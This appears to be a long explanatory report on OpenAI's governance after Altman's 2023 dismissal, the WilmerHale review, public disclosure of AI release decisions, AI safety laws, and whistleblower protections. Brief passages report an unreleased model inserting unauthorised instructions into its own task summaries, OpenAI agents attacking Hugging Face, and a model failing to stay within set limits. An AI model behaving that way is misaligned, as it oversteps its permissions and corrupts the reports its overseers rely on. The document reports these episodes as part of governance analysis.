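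Altman demanded the resignations of the directors who had opposed him, while the departing directors wanted the allegations investigated. NDTV reports that Altman sent Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a proposal for a new board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, with "me as CEO and then Bret handles the investigation". OpenAI ended up with that board, and Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review.

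Altman could not appoint directors himself. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so its sitting directors chose their successors, and the new line-up needed the agreement of those who had dismissed him, including D'Angelo. The new board was therefore a compromise, but Altman had helped to negotiate who would investigate him.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm started on 8 December 2023 and took three months. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board, and published a summary of a few hundred words. It lists these main findings:

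- The directors' statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and their reasons for it.
- They acted because they had lost trust in Altman. They were not reacting to worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
- They rushed, gave key stakeholders no notice, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman address their concerns.
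- They had broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Most of these findings concern the directors rather than Altman. They establish that the directors sincerely believed he had not been candid, but no published finding addresses whether they were right. The phrase about removal is also weaker than it sounds, because conduct that does not *require* dismissal may still justify it. WilmerHale accepted that the board was entitled to dismiss him.

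The finding on safety describes the directors' motives. It doesn't settle whether Altman misled anyone about safety, one of the allegations in Sutskever's memos, because a director can object to hearing something false about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous.

People also disagree about how much the lawyers examined. OpenAI says they evaluated the management and governance issues brought to the old board, plus others they found themselves. TheZvi, summarising The New Yorker's reporting, describes a much narrower inquiry into possible crimes, designed to acquit Altman. The committee's instructions to WilmerHale would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

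### Whether a written report exists

OpenAI probably has no full report to publish. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation found that the review never produced a written one. The lawyers gave their findings orally instead. This fits OpenAI's announcement, which describes WilmerHale briefing the committee several times but does not mention a written report.

Some other accounts imply that there was a written report. In March 2024, OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers submitted "their report" that day. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, later wrote that OpenAI had not made the report public. Both may have been using "report" loosely to mean the findings. Neither describes a document that anyone has seen, so The New Yorker's more specific account is more convincing.

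It is also unclear who besides Taylor and Summers heard the briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received them, but a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". OpenAI appointed three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, on the day it announced the outcome. If the anonymous source is right, at least one director has had to supervise Altman without knowing what the lawyers found.

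An oral report becomes less useful as the people who heard it leave. Summers left the board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). Taylor is the only committee member still on the board, so a director who wants the details now has to rely on his memory or ask WilmerHale, which presumably kept its notes.

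Lawyers often have good reasons not to put their findings in writing. US law protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and a company that publishes its lawyers' findings risks losing that protection for the interviews behind them. Opponents in a lawsuit will also try to obtain any written report, and Musk had sued OpenAI eight days before the review ended.

In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's dismissal (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). Musk's lawyers later asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, arguing that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of them. Musk had his own reasons to want the findings kept out, but a company invites that objection when it publishes only its lawyers' conclusions.

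### The New Yorker's investigation

The fullest independent account of the dispute is *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They worked on the article for more than a year and spoke to over 100 people with some connection to Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say that Altman spoke to them more than a dozen times, including during the final fact-checking. They also obtained memos by Sutskever and private notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020. Amodei wrote in his notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

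Like Sutskever, the reporters found no "smoking gun". They describe many small episodes, some of them trivial. In one, colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a champion table-tennis player, then discovered that he was among the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. Most of the reporters' sources said they could not rely on what Altman told them. The complaints predate OpenAI. NDTV reports that senior staff at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice asked its board to dismiss him. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes the reporters' account of how Altman left that firm.

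Farrow says Altman admitted some problems. Altman talked about being a people-pleaser and changing over time, and said he had needed to adapt to new circumstances. Farrow thinks Altman is facing the consequences of this habit more sincerely than before, and disagrees with critics who call him Machiavellian.

The sources, Sutskever, Amodei and former chief technology officer Mira Murati, all left OpenAI to start AI companies, so they might benefit from damage to Altman's reputation. But Amodei's notes describe events before he founded Anthropic, and Sutskever sent his memos while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. Murati repeated some of her criticism in video testimony at the 2026 trial, saying that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government.

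Former colleagues may also have reasons to keep quiet. According to the article, after Murati started her own company, Josh Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital and an ally of Altman, called her and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation". Kushner's representative said this account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he did not know about the call.

The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI, as the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said on air. The deal would have given the magazine a reason to be lenient with Altman. The reporters also rejected rumours that his rivals had been spreading about his private life, so they did not print just anything that would hurt him. TheZvi, who is very critical of Altman, thought the magazine's article was mostly fair but too inclined to make things look suspicious.

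Even formal board records may be inaccurate, according to the article. Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the for-profit structure that Altman proposed early in his time as chief executive. According to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against it, and a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further". The minutes, however, record an abstention. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and says that several employees remember him abstaining. An error in the minutes could mislead later investigators.

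### What the new board changed

When the review ended, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on the company's mission. The hotline addresses a weakness, since the earlier complaint depended on an executive who happened to sit on the board. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who reads the reports or what happens when one concerns the chief executive.

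The text of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy is still private. OpenAI used to state in its tax filings that it would show the policy to anyone who asked, but when a Wired reporter asked in December 2023, the company said its practice had changed. The audit committee, which reviews conflicts of interest, does not appear in the March 2024 announcement, although the board has mentioned it elsewhere. The public doesn't know how often the committee meets or whether it has ever refused a deal.

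The group that would investigate Altman has also changed. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another such director under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. These two did not approve the company's recent decisions and could press for an inquiry, but they would need several other directors to vote with them. Anthropic's trustees could at least intervene from outside the company's board.

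### Did the review settle the matter?

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it investigated Sam Altman properly. The law firm it hired, WilmerHale, had the documents and the witnesses. The firm accepted that the old board had acted within its powers, so its findings were not entirely flattering to Altman. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the old directors had also acted in good faith. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was on the new board that unanimously backed him. Boards rarely publish their lawyers' findings, and staff talk more freely when they expect confidentiality. The old directors had not investigated thoroughly, so it would be odd to trust their judgment over the review's.

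Critics can reply that the review was very unlikely to go against Altman. He had been back at work for more than three months, and most of the staff had threatened to leave if he did not return. A finding that he had lied to directors would have restarted the crisis. He had also proposed the board and the person who would handle the investigation. Taylor and Summers may have been impartial, but this arrangement gave outsiders little reason to assume so. Some of OpenAI's directors were also dissatisfied and told The New Yorker that doubts about the review could create what one called "a need for another investigation".

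The review is good evidence that the old directors meant what they said, and that the lawyers found nothing that required OpenAI to remove Altman. It is weak evidence about his candour, because no finding on that has been published. Confidentiality only partly explains this. OpenAI could have published a short list of the allegations with a finding on each, without naming witnesses. It could also have kept a written report private but let every new director read it.

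### A published report: WorldCom

In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasts WilmerHale's OpenAI review with the firm's long public reports on Enron and WorldCom, two US companies that collapsed after accounting frauds.

WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. Three directors who joined the board afterwards investigated, with lawyers from a firm that later became part of WilmerHale. In June 2003 they published a report of more than 300 pages. They traced over $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries and concluded that the former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had given both the market and the board a false picture of the company. They also criticised the old board for approving more than $400 million in loans and guarantees to Ebbers, who had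 borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares.

New directors can evidently publish harsh findings about a chief executive, as WorldCom's did, and Taylor and Summers were also new to OpenAI's board. But Ebbers had left WorldCom in April 2002 and was not negotiating to come back. WorldCom was bankrupt, and prosecutors and the SEC were already investigating, so it had less to lose from publishing and could show its creditors that it had changed. OpenAI had a valuable business, a new lawsuit and a chief executive it wanted to keep. False accounting entries are also easier to prove than a lack of candour, which may depend on two people's memories of a conversation.

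## What outsiders learn about leaders' safety decisions

Several times a year, large AI developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which is far more often than boards investigate their chief executives. The developers publish long documents about each release, but these mostly describe the model. Outsiders seldom learn who made the decision, what advice that person received, or whether they followed it.

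### From test results to launch

Companies describe their safety work in several kinds of document. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its test results. Some companies, including Anthropic, also publish periodic risk reports that assess the dangers of their models.

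OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a published outline of how the company gets from test results to a launch. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research that could speed up the building of better models. If a model reaches the "High" level in any area, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at the "Critical" level it must have them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's introduction to the framework, the group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive then decides, and a board committee oversees him.

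| Stage | Who acts | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Technical staff, sometimes with outside testers | The results that OpenAI puts in the system card |
| **Advice** | The Safety Advisory Group | The safeguards that OpenAI settled on, but not who argued for what |
| **Decision** | The chief executive or his delegate | The launch |
| **Oversight** | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee's members and powers, but not its proceedings |

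A system card could be entirely accurate and still omit the most important disagreement about a launch. If the advisory group asked for two more months of testing and the chief executive refused, the card would report the completed tests and the safeguards in place at launch, but readers could not tell that the advisers had wanted to wait. OpenAI's employees can find out more, because the framework lets them ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

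The advisers also depend on the person they advise. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the chief executive appointed them for one-year terms and could overrule them, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The 2025 version does not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI later replaced somebody who had disagreed. A chief executive probably needs the power to overrule advisers, who may be too cautious or wrong, but outsiders cannot count how often he uses it.

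The main check on Altman is the safety committee of OpenAI's board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee that year. Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders have to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee can delay a release. When Fortune (2025) covered the committee, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. According to Fortune, the other three members also sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

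Confidentiality probably helps staff speak freely, but a yearly count of delayed releases would reveal very little confidential information. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether a committee has had no reason to step in or is too weak to do so.

### Disputed decisions at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman told her something untrue about a safety decision. In a video deposition that lawyers played on 6 May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board's pre-release review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (Exame, 2026) reports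 that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched on 6 November 2023, eleven days before OpenAI's board of directors dismissed Altman.

Murati took part in the conversation and spoke under oath, so her account is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. She now runs a competitor, but she testified that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy. Her answer still depends on comparing what two men told her, and she might not have been able to tell if Altman had simply misunderstood the lawyers.

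Altman testified the following week. He denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His lawyers filed a brief objecting to the accusations Musk's lawyer had put to him, Tech Brew reports. The verdict against Musk did not settle whether Murati was right. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

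In an earlier dispute, over GPT-4, Altman allegedly told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), which draws on Ronan Farrow's summary of his New Yorker article, reports that Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. This allegation should be easier to test than most of those against Altman because it concerns whether specific approvals exist, and OpenAI could publish the panel's records from that winter.

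Microsoft's unreviewed test of the model in India took place around the same time, and Altman did not mention it during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that the breach "was kind of completely ignored", as TheZvi quotes him. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using OpenAI's model, then confirmed it. Microsoft ran the test, so the complaint against Altman is mainly that he kept it from the directors.

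Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, Khaleej Times reports. Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but Toner, who has no such ties, has made the same complaint.

The last dispute is about resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. On this account, Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Murati, who later testified about Altman's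 candour. She told him to stop pressing, saying the promise had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Morris (2024) reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than ten days before it announced a new safety committee.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had in July 2023, while the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of everything it had later. For 2 per cent of the later total to equal the promise, the total would have had to grow tenfold:

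**20% × old total = 2% × new total, so new total = 10 × old total**

OpenAI was growing fast, but probably not tenfold in the ten months the team existed. However, it had promised the 20 per cent over four years, so it had not strictly missed a deadline when it closed the team.

The public learned about these disputes long after the decisions. Fortune reported the shortfall in computing power in May 2024. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an extract from a biography of Altman that described the disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in detail. The delays below run from each event to the first detailed press report.

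| Dispute | When it happened | First detailed report | Delay | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval of GPT-4 features** | Late 2022 | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | About 27 months | Altman's general denial in court |
| **Early release in India** | Late 2022 | The New York Times, June 2024 | About 18 months | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| **Computing power for safety** | Promise made in July 2023 | Fortune, May 2024 | About 10 months | OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for commercial work |
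| **Legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo** | By 6 November 2023 | The Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | At least 16 months, and 30 until lawyers played Murati's testimony | Altman's general denial in court |

All of this came from insiders who spoke to journalists or testified. By March 2025 OpenAI had released several newer models, so the information was no longer of much use to customers who might have cared about GPT-4's approvals.

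### Decisions in 2026

Anthropic publicly weakened one of its main promises. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, calls this a downgrade made under competitive pressure. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on.

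Anthropic published the new policy itself, so outsiders learned of the change at once. But the text doesn't show which leaders wanted the change or whether the staff responsible for safety agreed with it. As large shareholders, Anthropic's founders had a personal financial interest in the decision.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests. OpenAI said that it had chosen not to release the model over safety concerns and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. However, companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public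 may never see the full results for this one.

A day later, the New York Times reported the opposite decision by OpenAI executives. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two employees had emailed the executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. The Times saw the messages, according to the report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). If "months" means at least two, the public learned of the warnings at least four and a half months after the employees sent them.

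This is a rare case in which outsiders can see both the advice leaders received and how they responded. But the article refers only to "executives", so readers cannot tell whether Altman made the decision.

OpenAI has also started to report some failures itself. In September it disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted unauthorised instructions into its own task summaries, according to Outlook India's *You Are Freed* (2026). The disclosure was part of a new framework for reporting misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. But OpenAI was late to notify Australia of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a delay gives the government less time to protect people's records, and the government also needs to find out when the company's leaders knew about the intrusion.

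### What AI safety laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework must cover how the company uses its risk assessments when it decides on a release, and how its internal governance ensures that staff apply the rules. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. But the law does not require a company to say who approved a model or whether any advisers objected.

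OpenAI's compliance is already in dispute. In May 2026 it published the document that the law requires, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers four categories of risk, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It describes three tiers of severity for most categories. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times by releasing models without assigning them a tier in any category. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. The framework's wording gives OpenAI some basis for this claim, because it commits the company to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

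A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI, and only California's attorney general can sue. The law also lets each company write its own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the only requirement is to follow through on them. A company can therefore lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

In its framework, OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations where appropriate. A regulator or court that obtained this document might be able to see whether OpenAI's leaders went against the group's advice, but SB 53 gives the public no right to read it.

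SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot read the reports, though from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary. The deadline runs from discovery, so company leaders have some influence over it when they decide how many people look for incidents and how quickly someone classifies them.

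New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state and provide information about their ownership. No other requirement in these laws comes closer to covering leaders' financial interests.

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework has good reason to compare the advisers' recommendations with what the chief executive did. An audit could therefore uncover overruled advice even if no rule specifically requires auditors to look for it, but the public would benefit only if it could read the result.

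The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to disclose more about the decision itself. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each model, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risks, describes how the company decided to go ahead and states whether input from outsiders informed the decision. They must also assign internal responsibility for managing and overseeing these risks. METR's (2025) outline of what a framework should contain under the code and SB 53 includes a structured process for deciding whether to proceed. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

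| | Who decided | Advice that leaders overruled | Leaders' conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | The company describes its process but need not name anyone | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Much the same as California | No duty to disclose | Ownership information, which goes to the state |
| **Illinois' SB 315** | An auditor may find out | An auditor may find out | Outside the usual scope of a safety audit |
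| **EU code of practice** | The AI Office receives an account of how the company decided | It may appear in that account | No duty to disclose |

These rules largely leave out conflicts of interest because lawmakers wrote them to control dangerous products. A developer could probably comply with all four even if its chief executive owned a third of the firm that ran its safety tests.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

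Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which they should have a board committee on safety, among other controls, but no court can enforce it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of leaving companies to supervise themselves. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee when the company's executives rejected the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Such a committee can act only on the information it receives, and nobody has reported that it received these warnings.

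Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, who could examine leaders' safety decisions more closely. With an employee's access, they could read internal discussions, ask staff what they recommended and compare the answers with the system card. They would not have to rely on the company to decide which facts matter.

How much the public learns will depend on the terms of the evaluators' arrangement with the company. Evaluators who need the company's permission to publish can inform its board but may be unable to tell the public about a rejected recommendation. Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful if the company can end the arrangement at any time. Employee-level access may not include the chief executive's messages or investments, which most employees cannot see.

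An evaluator at OpenAI in 2023 would probably not have heard what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. But the evaluator might have noticed that the model was heading for launch without a review, and could have asked Kwon the same question Murati did. The public could have found out within weeks, but only if the evaluator had been free to publish the answer.

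## Employees as a source: secrecy agreements and whistleblower protection

Employees know when a chief executive has rejected their advice, while an outside evaluator would have to find out. They also run the tests and see the models months before the public does. Whistleblowers, insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger, could therefore tell outsiders about a bad decision early enough to make a difference, but those at AI companies have a lot to lose by doing so.

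### What keeps employees quiet

Almost everyone who works at an AI developer signs a confidentiality agreement. Companies have good reason to require one, since a rival or a foreign government could use a model's technical details. OpenAI (2026) tells current and former staff that they may raise concerns but may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

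A non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticising a company, often as a condition of keeping money or shares. It can cover opinions, as well as facts that are already public, so a former engineer with no confidential information to reveal may still be barred from calling the company careless.

Employees also receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years loses $2 million if the company dismisses them halfway through. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company usually decides who can sell and when. Anthropic's listing weakens this control, because its staff can sell vested shares on the open market once any restrictions on early sales end.

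Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a person known for complaining may struggle to find another job at one of them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety-minded team and cut its funding, some of its members speak out, and the company breaks up the team.

Complaining internally can be riskier than going straight to a regulator. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers at the SEC had first told their employer, but that such people made up 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders.) If the two groups are comparable, the relative risk is:

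**(95% ÷ 75%) ÷ (5% ÷ 25%) = about 6**

On these figures, people who complained internally first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The groups may well differ, but part of the explanation is that an employer cannot punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to mention it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take away compensation that employees had already earned.

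Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Most people in his position presumably signed, and the agreement stopped them from explaining their silence.

Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he "did not know this was happening", and that he should have known. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to accept. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for employees' shares, and those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to take shares back or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee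 to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested shares. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the power he said he knew nothing about, though it does not prove that he had read the clause, because chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon's letter is harder to explain as an oversight, because the threat is in plain language. Kwon told Vox that his team had spotted the problem about a month earlier and that he was responsible for how long it had gone on.

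Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company deserved credit for the change but that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

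Hilton and Kokotajlo were among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published a letter on 4 June 2024 titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or that threaten people's shares for it
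- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support what TechRepublic quotes as "a culture of open criticism"
- refrain from punishing employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee who was wrong about the danger could publish valuable secrets needlessly. But without a right like this, a company can ignore a warning indefinitely.

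In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC. They alleged that its agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. The SEC can act against private companies over such agreements. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, so outsiders may never learn how it handled the OpenAI complaint.

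Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such terms. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some were unclear about whether people could say they had signed one. It said it had started removing the clauses in June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Dismissals are harder for outsiders to judge than written agreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said the company told him he lost his job partly because he had sent directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a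 male employee, which she denies, and that the decision had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. Neither outsiders nor other employees can be sure who is right in either case, and that doubt alone may keep employees quiet.

### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. It has many separate laws, most of which protect people who report illegal conduct. This leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, because releasing a poorly tested model may be dangerous without being illegal.

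California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee who works under California law is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. Child-safety concerns about a chatbot would rarely meet this threshold.

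| | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law** | All employees under California law | Suspected breaches of the law, including SB 53 |
| **SB 53's extra protection** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial catastrophic dangers, even if legal |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal)** | Staff of listed companies and their subsidiaries | Suspected fraud, including fraud against shareholders |
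| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, not in force)** | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to substantial dangers |

None of these protects an employee for going to a journalist. SB 53's extra protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, according to the bill's text on FindLaw.

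Suppose an engineer tests a model and finds that it gives dangerous help with making a biological weapon. The engineer later comes to believe the chief executive told the board the model had passed. The engineer is probably a covered employee because safety testing is part of the job, while a colleague in sales who heard the same story probably would not be. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof.

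If the company has not released the model and its safeguards work, there may be no specific and substantial danger to report, even though the chief executive deceived the directors. SB 53's ban on false statements may not cover what a chief executive tells directors in private. The engineer would be better protected if the company had repeated the claim in a published risk summary or had broken its own safety framework, since either could violate SB 53. The law also doesn't list directors among the people an employee may tell. A court would probably decide that the board has authority over every employee, but the engineer would be relying on that interpretation.

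Other laws protect some engineers more than others. Sarbanes-Oxley has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026, and it covers xAI's staff through SpaceX. An engineer at either company who reasonably believed that the lie was also deceiving shareholders would have some protection, even after reporting it only to a supervisor. OpenAI's engineers generally lack this protection because the company is private. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the SEC's own whistleblower programme protects people against retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

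Engineers who lose their jobs anyway would have to sue. SB 53 lets those who win recover their lawyers' fees, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises it for lacking a proper set of remedies or a time limit for claims. An engineer facing a company with OpenAI's resources might reasonably prefer to settle, and the settlement could well include another secrecy agreement.

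### The federal bill

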